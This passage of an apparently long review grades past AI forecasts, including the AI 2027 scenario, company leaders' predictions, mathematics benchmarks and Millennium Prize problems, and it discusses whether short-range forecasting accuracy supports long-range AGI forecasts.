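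An independent tracker divided the story into 53 predictions. In spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups add up to 27, or 51% of the total. Without the emerging and untestable predictions, they make up 87% of the remaining 31. Neither percentage is directly comparable with a pace of 65%, because the tracker counts a prediction as confirmed however small or easy it was. Some were very easy, and the authors noted that their description of how companies train a model to follow instructions was already true when they published it.

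The tracker's maintainer also noticed that security predictions had tended to come true earlier than capability predictions, a difference that a single pace multiplier doesn't show. In the story, an AI model becomes a formidable hacker in early 2027, but Anthropic reported about a year before then that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

### What company leaders said

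In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that a year later "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Only the first prediction is definite enough to grade.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the first statement a little over seven months later. The result depends on which code is counted.

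| Meaning of "the code" | AI's share after about seven months | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional software | Well short of 90% | Missed |
| Code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase | About 50% | Missed |
| Everything useful at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Arguable |
| Code from some teams at Anthropic | About 90% | Correct |

Amodei told an interviewer in October 2025 that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams". Redwood Research considered the prediction false and objected mainly that he had not admitted this. Its grader interpreted Amodei as giving the prediction roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six months. Under the log score, a skeptic who had given it a 20% chance would have beaten him by $\log_2(0.80/0.35)$, or 1.2 bits, a modest margin for one question.

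In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor also marked the claim false and argued that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. A reader objected that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code. A year after Amodei made the claim, the technology blog Daring Fireball revisited it in *Claim Chowder* (2026). The blogger had expected to find it laughable, but concluded that Amodei was wrong only in putting it too simply.

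Other leaders made broader claims:

- Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor rates this mostly false, with the caution that AI is far better at some things than at others. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might arrive that year and otherwise "next year for sure", meaning by the end of 2026.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and change what companies produce. He also said that AGI would "probably get developed" during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.
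- At Davos in January 2025, Amodei predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things".
- Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields.

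### Slightly early or mostly wrong

Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) gives them a much worse record. As of September 2026, it had settled five of the 11 predictions it followed and counted four as missed, including Amodei's on code, Musk's on AI smarter than any human, and Altman's on agents.

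These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Redwood Research estimated that Amodei's 90% would take 9 to 15 months under a reasonable definition of the code. That is a miss in the ledger because the deadline had passed, but close enough under Todd's rule. Both are reasonable ways to judge a six-month forecast, but Todd's rule allows more delay for longer forecasts. Anthropic's date for powerful AI was about 22 months away when the company gave it. Allowing three times as long would extend the deadline to September 2030, and few people would call a forecast that far off slightly early.

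The ledger also marks Altman's statement as missed, although he said only that agents "may" join the workforce. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training radiologists. The ledger grades him on whether AI displaced radiologists, whose number in the US rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows that his advice was bad, but not whether AI could read scans more accurately than they could. The ledger's one success is Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He had given this a probability of at least 16%, so he may well have thought it unlikely.

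The choice of which predictions to grade matters as much as how strictly they are graded. The ledger is meant to record the "loudest" predictions, which tend to have early dates. Suppose 100 people predict when a milestone will be reached, and their dates fall evenly on both sides of the correct one. If journalists quote only the ten earliest, every quoted prediction is too early, even though the group had no bias. Taylor found that most of the collected predictions for 2025 overestimated AI, and warned of this selection effect.

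The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so its closed entries have a 100% failure rate by design. They include a 1970 forecast, attributed to Marvin Minsky, that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky said the journalist had made it up.

### The State of AI Report's record

A forecaster who publishes a set of predictions every year and later grades all of them avoids this kind of selection. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has done so since 2018. Of 69 graded predictions, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

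With half credit, predictions in the 2018 to 2024 editions scored 75% on products and company behavior, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Many of the misses had the right direction but were too early. For example, the 2023 edition predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

It is hard to tell whether 48% is good, because the predictions don't include probabilities and most are about unusual events. Always answering "no" on those would probably score higher.

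The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and publishes a reason for each verdict, which lets readers see how much judgment is involved. It predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, and counted this as a hit because Kimi K3 led one ranking, for web development. It also predicted that opposition to data centers would sway certain elections in 2026, and graded this as partly right before the November elections, when the prediction was still unresolved. It graded two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits and five as partial hits, so half of that year's grades depend on how lenient the standard for a partial hit is.

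### What a fair grading needs

Forecasters should fix their claims, the measures and the way to combine them before the results are known. *AI 2027* made many numerical predictions, but the choice between averaging categories and averaging individual predictions could still move its score from 58% to 84%. Forecasters should also fix their probabilities in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If those probabilities are right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should come true. If all ten come true, the forecaster was too cautious, but a list of correct predictions without probabilities would not show this.

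Somebody other than the forecaster should decide the outcomes. Forecasters sometimes grade themselves strictly, as when the AI Futures Project was harsher about SWE-bench than an outside reviewer was. But Amodei described his own prediction more favorably than the evidence supported, and readers can't know in advance which kind of grader they have. Outside graders have interests too, especially if they run a website devoted to failed predictions. They can limit their own discretion by writing down what would change a verdict. On the *Situational Awareness* scorecard, for example, the grader commits to reopening the question about open models if they fall more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

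A scorecard should also count the claims that nobody can test yet, or at all. Concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so leaving out the rest makes a scenario look more thoroughly tested than it is. In the *AI 2027* tracker, 17 of the 53 predictions were confirmed or ahead of schedule, 4 were behind, and the other 32 had no final answer. The share the scenario gets right could therefore range from 32%, if all 32 fail, to 92%, if they all come true.

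## Forecasts about mathematics compared with results

Forecasts about mathematics take less interpretation to grade than scenarios do, because a test answer is right or wrong and a computer can check a formal proof. Since 2021, forecasters have used contests, surveys, panels and open platforms to predict how AI would do on school competitions, research-level exercises and famous unsolved problems. Many of those forecasts can now be compared with results, and nearly all predicted scores that were too low or dates that were too late.

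### The 2021 contest on MATH

MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In August 2021 the best model solved 6.9% of them. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create the benchmark, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score as of each June from 2022 to 2025. Their median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and 52% for June 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, who had expected the benchmark to stay hard for years.

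At the end of June 2022, Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%, almost the level that the forecasters had expected for mid-2025. Google had trained it on extra mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and used its most common answer from many attempts at each problem.

In log-odds, both median forecasts imply that scores would rise steadily, by about 0.7 a year. The actual rise in the first year was 2.6, nearly as much as the forecasters had expected in four years.

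Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, could revise their answers until four months after Minerva's result, but they still underestimated progress on MATH. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave the eventual result a probability of 21.4% and superforecasters 9.3%.

### Gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger, and OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models. The threshold for a gold medal was 35.

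In the XPT, experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had recorded differing forecasts even earlier, in November 2021. Yudkowsky, who expected AI to advance in sudden jumps, gave at least 16% to a gold medal by 2025. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, looked up past problems and medal thresholds and gave about 8%.

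| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, XPT | 2.3% | 0.955 | −3.77 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | −2.53 |
| Experts, XPT | 8.6% | 0.835 | −2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | −1.83 |

All four did much worse than a 50% forecast, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The two XPT groups had nearly the same Brier score, but their log scores differed more because the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

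Yudkowsky gave an AI reaching gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 about twice the probability that Christiano did. Christiano had agreed in advance that this difference would be worth one bit of credit, so someone who had considered their two views of AI progress equally plausible should now favor Yudkowsky's by two to one. That is a small shift. Christiano's forecast of a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad up to 2025 also looks good, since both gold-level systems failed on that year's sixth problem.

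If both systems had lost one more point, the answer would have been No and the superforecasters would have had the best score in the table. Even then, their forecast of 2.3% would have been hard to defend, because the systems would have missed by only one point.

### FrontierMath

Only one forecast was almost exact. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, by the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual best score was 40.7%.

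That accuracy was partly luck. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and the best score was 2% when it opened. In December OpenAI announced its model o3 with a score of about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, that median was about 30 points below the final result, while the median among people who answered afterwards was about 10 points above it. The 40% figure therefore combines answers from two groups, with medians of roughly 11% and 51%. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its forecast would have been among the least accurate of the year.

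The later group's forecast was too high mainly because it started from 24%, a figure from OpenAI, which had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI, whose tests also determined the outcome, measured o3 at only 18.7%. The forecast rise from 24% to 51% is 1.2 in log-odds. The same log-odds rise from 18.7% gives 43%, very close to the result.

Respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well. Their ranges were meant to have an 80% chance of containing the answer, and 76.5% of the 132 usable ones contained it. An Epoch AI researcher was less successful when he forecast from the benchmark's design. He thought a score of 75% by the end of 2025 was a reasonable forecast because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. But these levels did not match how hard the problems were for AI, partly because models could sometimes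 guess an answer from an informal argument, although the problems were meant to be guessproof.

Members of LEAP, the standing panel of experts and superforecasters, predicted FrontierMath scores for later years and did much worse. Todd, who joined in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most, forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The score passed his 2026 figure within months and reached 94% by September 2026. According to the news site Aigazine, only 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to solve the benchmark by 2030. LEAP set the threshold for solving it at 90%.

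So one benchmark made one group of forecasters look excellent and another look poor. Much of the difference lies in the years they had to predict. Here is what an analyst could have calculated for the end of 2026 by assuming that 2025's progress, from 18.7% to 40.7%, would repeat itself:

| Method | Best score at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Todd's forecast of August 2025 | 32% |
| Same gain in percentage points as in 2025 | 63% |
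| Same gain in log-odds as in 2025 | 67% |
| Actual score, by September | 94% |

The score rose about four times as fast in 2026 as in 2025, measured in log-odds. The AI Digest respondents had to forecast a year of moderate progress that began just after a jump, while LEAP's panelists had to forecast a year that included a new jump, with no sign of it in the earlier scores.

Todd's forecasts are also not very consistent with each other. Going from 32% to 97% in four years requires the log-odds to rise by about 1.1 a year, which matches the actual pace of 2025. But reaching only 32% by the end of 2026 would have required a rise of just 0.4 in the two years after o3. The pace he forecast for the late 2020s was reasonable, but his near-term forecast assumed that progress had almost stopped.

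### Unsolved problems

In December 2024, researchers in Grace's survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank. OpenAI did this in September 2026. The 2023 version of the survey described the task as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem, and counted it as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. If the 2024 survey kept this definition, the forecast was off by even more, because the task was feasible by September 2025, nine months after the researchers answered.

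The 2023 median was 2050, 27 years away. The date moved about four years later between the two surveys, even though a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2024. Only about 250 people answered each task question in 2023, so some of this movement may be due to chance.

LEAP asked a slightly easier question, since AI only had to solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, but the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%. Optimists pointed to the Olympiad medals and to FrontierMath. Skeptics answered that gifted teenagers can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas mathematicians can spend a career on a Millennium problem. One panelist cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we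 were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about those problems.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter terms. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast for a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, median | 2025 | 60% by 2040 |
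| Todd | 2025 | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | June 2026 | 50% by December 2035 |

OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, three months after the date of that Metaculus median. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. A fluid that starts smooth and is acted on by a smooth force can develop a singularity in finite time, as a vortex shrinks and spins ever faster.

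On 1 September, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six open Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The number of agents grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000, and they found the Navier-Stokes proof in about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars.

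OpenAI had started after hearing rumors that two of the problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says that its staff and agents did not see the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their Codex sessions helped to improve its models. This possibility matters for questions like the one on Metaculus, which require the AI to work independently.

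On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. The proof came 14 years later, and none of the forecasts in the table put much probability on a date that early.

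Assuming the same chance of a solution every year, the researchers' median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of one within the 21 months that the September result took. That is close to Todd's 7%, which he now calls "woefully off". The LEAP question for 2027 will probably still resolve as No because of the Clay Institute's waiting period, which would give Todd a Brier score of 0.005. His score would be 0.865 if the question counted the September result.

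Todd names one person who did expect such results, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The AI critic Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 prediction as "pure fantasy". A single success among many bold predictions is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

### Testing the explanations

Todd gives three explanations for his errors, one of which is that he assumed too slow a trend. Benchmark results support this explanation. The best MATH score rose by about 1.8 a year in log-odds between August 2021 and June 2023, while Steinhardt's forecasters had expected 0.7. FrontierMath scores rose by more than 3 a year between late 2024 and September 2026.

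Much of the progress came in jumps, so a steeper trend line would not have solved the problem. Someone who extended Minerva's jump for another year would have predicted 93% on MATH for June 2023, when the best score was about 70%. A forecaster who expects jumps but doesn't know when they will happen should keep a moderate median and give much more probability to very high scores.

Todd also says he was wrong to read scores in percentage points, but this explains less of the record in mathematics. Steinhardt's forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, while a straight line from 6.9% to Steinhardt's 52% passes through about 17% at that date, so they were not extrapolating in a straight line. On FrontierMath, the two ways of extending 2025's progress differ by only four points, because the curve is nearly straight in the middle of the range.

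The mistake matters much more when scores are low. On LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best models had solved one problem in fifteen, LEAP's median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 but only 33% in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If the expert had expected the log-odds to keep rising at the first year's pace, the 2030 forecast would have been about 81%.

His remaining explanation is that he expected a large gap between solving hard exercises with known answers and finding something new. LEAP's skeptics reasonably made the same distinction, but AI went from Olympiad gold to the Navier–Stokes proof in only 14 months. FrontierMath scores reached 94% in the same month as the proof.

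Some of the gap between exercises and discoveries remains. In September, OpenAI attempted six Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, using thousands of agents. Alpöge, an expert, spent months guiding Claude to the Riemann proof. But most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). For many open problems, then, the gap was much smaller than forecasters had assumed.

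Forecasters who considered the Millennium problems one at a time may also have overlooked how closely the chances of solving them are connected. A system good enough to solve one can try all the others in the same week. Two of the six remaining problems were solved within eleven weeks of each other.

### Why other fields may be different

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers certified it within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Lean's standard mathematical library, where experts had vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that the code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted every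 step.

Few other fields have a way to settle such a large claim in a day. Fast checking helps AI developers as well as referees. During training, a program can grade millions of attempts without human help, and after training, a company can run 10,000 agents and discard the failed attempts. Mathematicians also need no laboratory, patients or permits. A new drug must go through years of trials, however quickly AI designs it, and managers may disagree about whether a business plan was good even after carrying it out.

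Even within mathematics, AI has advanced fastest on the part a computer can check. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whom Torres cites, expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it. Lean can confirm that each step follows, but it cannot show which ideas matter or help people use them elsewhere. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that work to take years.

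Forecasts about mathematics predicted progress too late, but that does not justify moving every AI forecast earlier. Researchers expected laundry-folding robots too early, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment so far. The record in mathematics is most relevant to fields such as programming and theoretical computer science, where software can test much of the work. Even in programming, code that passes automatic tests is often not good enough to use.

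## Whether short-range accuracy supports long-range forecasts

Nobody can yet grade a forecast of AGI, so people who rely on long-range forecasts tend to judge them by short-range ones, such as forecasts about a mathematics test, which can be graded within a year or two. They assume that forecasters who did well on recent questions will also be right about the 2030s and 2040s, or that a trend that has held for several years will continue through those decades. After LEAP's panel misjudged LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that it wanted to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions "to see what they believe about other topics".

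Some policy research already relies on short-range accuracy to choose between long-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, which analyzes whether faster science is worth the added danger, uses the superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe instead of the XPT experts' higher ones, partly because of the superforecasters' record. In one study, they had been better than academics at estimating the range of effects that development programs would have several years later. The paper calls this evidence scant and "a far cry from forecasting biocatastrophes over the next century".

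### The XPT correlations

The Forecasting Research Institute used the XPT to test whether accurate short-term forecasters hold distinctive views about the long term. Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, it divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' short-term accuracy therefore gave almost no reason to favor higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

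Short-range skill may still help at long range despite this result. The institute could compare short-range accuracy only with beliefs about 2100, because nobody knows the right answers yet. Suppose the true risk is 1%, skilled forecasters all answer close to 1%, and unskilled ones scatter widely on both sides. Accuracy and belief would then be uncorrelated, even though skill matters a great deal. A strong correlation would not have settled the matter either, because cautious people score well on short-term questions when nothing dramatic happens, and they may also give low estimates for 2100 out of habit.

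A sample of 38 questions also measures skill poorly, which makes any real correlation look smaller:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{share of score variation due to lasting skill}}$$

If that share is 30%, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as about 0.16. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the XPT would have had only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

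The accuracy score also combines very different subjects. Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so an overall score could hide a relationship that exists only for AI. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when the institute can test whether people who were accurate over two years were also accurate over eight. That is much closer to what users of long-range forecasts need to know.

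### Trends that agree now and diverge later

A trend's short-range success can be just as uninformative about its long-range accuracy. For example, one curve for METR's time horizon might double every five months, while another also takes five months to double at first, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the curves differ by only 15%, far less than METR's margin of error for a single model. They differ by a factor of 2.7 after two years, almost 30 after three, and about two million after four.

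Forecasters using either curve would have had an excellent record after one year. That record would be good evidence about the second year, but almost no help in choosing between the curves for the fourth.

### Long-range forecasts that have come due

The most direct test would be to grade many old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Muehlhauser looked for collections of such forecasts in 2019 and commissioned a new study of them. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from the results.

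Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise but hard to check. For example, whether 400 cities had more than a million people by 2000, as a 1980 forecast predicted, depends on how city boundaries are drawn. Some could be graded easily, including a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, which was only about 4% too high. But population changes slowly, and Muehlhauser points out that a high success rate means little without a baseline showing how easy the forecasts were. The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities and had little reason to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever went back to check the results.

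Philip Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but most of the questions in the Good Judgment Project, which produced the original superforecasters, covered only the next one to six months. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are necessarily clear-cut, unlike many real problems. People often cite an older Tetlock project, which asked experts about periods of up to 25 years, as proof that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy fell toward chance, but by less than he had assumed.

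Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored that project's longer forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), whatever probability a government chose as its threshold for acting, the nuclear specialists would have raised fewer false alarms than the generalists for the same number of correct warnings.

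This is good evidence that some long-range forecasting works. It also weakens the case for always preferring generalists with good short-range records, because subject knowledge mattered more in one of the two fields. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing variables and could score many countries over several periods. AGI would happen once, in a field where a year's progress has repeatedly surprised both specialists and generalists.

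### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Even without a long-range record, forecasters might justify a probability by explaining how they arrived at it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they can't do this for human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible foundations for such a number:

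- **Induction** means reasoning from similar past events. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have data on millions of drivers. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **Deduction** means calculating from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid, although they have never observed such an impact, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. No comparable theory covers technological progress and government.
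- **A track record** would allow people to trust a forecaster without an explanation. But skill at predicting elections need not carry over to an event unlike any that forecasters have been scored on.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scores can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose Fay always gives the true probability of an event. Gil does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that Fay would need about a hundred million questions to be reasonably sure of beating Gil on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

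Those numbers are so large because Fay and Gil answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Larger exaggerations take fewer questions to detect. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the chance of that result, assuming their forecasts were right, is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

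Researchers could detect whether forecasters exaggerate small risks if they collected enough forecasts of rare events. They would still have to assume that someone who judges the risk of coups or industrial accidents well can also judge the risk of extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about dissimilar events is therefore stronger than their argument about scoring.

Their essay is about extinction, and the objection applies less fully to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because forecasters can measure computing power, spending and performance on many tasks. But they have no good theory of how much of any of these AGI requires, which is why two members of the AI Futures Project could choose thresholds of 3 and 125 years for the same milestone.

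### Decisions without a reliable probability

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid making estimates. A government that refuses to restrict AI is assuming that the risk is low enough to accept, whether or not anyone writes down a number. A reader of their essay also questioned how they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction if the probability of extinction is unknowable.

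A decision may also require much less precision than critics suppose. In a comment on AI critic Marcus's newsletter, a risk researcher recommended starting with the probability at which a decision would change. A $1 billion precaution that would prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster exceeds 0.1%, so estimates of 0.4% and 3% lead to the same decision. If the precaution costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to 1% and the two estimates lead to different decisions.

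Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that a government should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to citizens who don't share its assumptions. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader replied that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

Another reply is to forecast intermediate milestones, which can be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that success with AI milestones is evidence of future success with similar ones, but they warn that a milestone can be too narrow to matter. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor considered that forecast reasonable, because the question defined parity by examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science, but said it had little relevance to policy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and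 Tetlock, 2022) likewise describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive".

For example, two forecasters, Elena and Farid, might disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2035 and also forecast an earlier milestone, whether AI will complete a month-long project without help by the end of 2028.

| | Elena | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the 2028 milestone | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2035 if AI reaches it | 70% | 30% |
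| Chance of AGI by 2035 if AI misses it | 20% | 5% |
| Overall chance of AGI by 2035 | 60% | 10% |

If AI reaches the milestone, Elena will have given that outcome four times the probability Farid did. An observer who trusted them equally and thinks the same understanding lies behind all their answers should now trust her four times as much as him, and give AGI by 2035 a chance of $0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 62\%$. An observer who thinks the milestone is no evidence of who understands the later step should still weight them equally and say 50%. Neither observer can tell from the result which of them is right. The assumption that the same understanding lies behind both forecasts matters less when the milestone is closer to AGI, but a closer milestone also gives less warning.

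### Five forecasts with one input

Agreement between methods could compensate for the weakness of each one, but the methods are much less independent than a 2026 review for the research organization RAND suggests. In the review, Sarma and colleagues observe that surveys, forecasting platforms and computing models have all moved toward earlier dates, and write that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal".

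Averaging forecasts cancels some of the error in assumptions that differ between forecasters, but none of the error in an assumption they all share. Suppose five forecasters think AGI requires 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 more doublings of some measure of ability, and all five use the same published doubling time of four months. Their forecasts run from 32 to 48 months and average 40. If the doubling time is really seven months, the same thresholds give 56 to 84 months, with an average of 70. All five forecasts are then much too early, although their close agreement looks reassuring.

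In general, if each forecast contains a shared error with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and a separate error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the average of $n$ forecasts has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}}.$$

If five forecasts share an error of four years and each has a separate error of two years, a single forecast is typically off by 4.5 years and the average of all five by 4.1. The average of five independent forecasts of the same quality would typically be off by 2.0 years. The five forecasts that share an input are together about as accurate as 1.2 independent ones, and adding thousands more would not bring the typical error below four years.

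In their November 2026 forecasts, Lifland and colleagues name METR's report on Anthropic as the biggest reason for moving their dates for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. They filtered their main model to match that report, and two of their simpler methods also extend figures from Anthropic. If the evidence from Anthropic is misleading, all three methods will fail together.

Panels and platforms also share inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked for AGI dates and forecasts of METR's time horizon in the same survey, and anyone on Metaculus can look up both sets of results. AI forecasters can be even less independent. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 ForecastBench questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

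The common movement toward earlier dates is still some evidence. Forecasters moved together largely because AI improved faster than most of them had expected, and an accurate shared measurement improves every forecast. They still disagree about the dates. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts predicted much slower progress than company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence. The strength of the evidence depends on how many separate measurements the forecasts are based on, not on how many forecasts there are.

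### Undisclosed evidence, funding and self-selection

AI companies hold much of the best evidence. They know how many experiments their agents run, how often those experiments fail and how much computing power each project uses. Outsiders see what the companies publish, and Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative. A company may exaggerate its progress to attract investors or understate it to avoid regulation and keep secrets from competitors, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

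Public test scores have similar problems. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems did not learn of OpenAI's funding until the day it announced its o3 score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a popular ranking that differed substantially from the version it released. Outside testers often measure lower scores than developers report.

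Much forecasting research depends on one funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra developed the Biological Anchors model for the organization, which also published Davidson's takeoff model and commissioned the 2019 Metaculus tournament. Muehlhauser, who wrote his review for the organization, says it has supported Tetlock's research as well. None of this shows that the funder influenced the results. Cotra's median of 2050 was later than most current forecasts, and a funder eager for alarm would have wanted an earlier date. But researchers who share a funder often share colleagues and assumptions too, so they may make the same mistakes.

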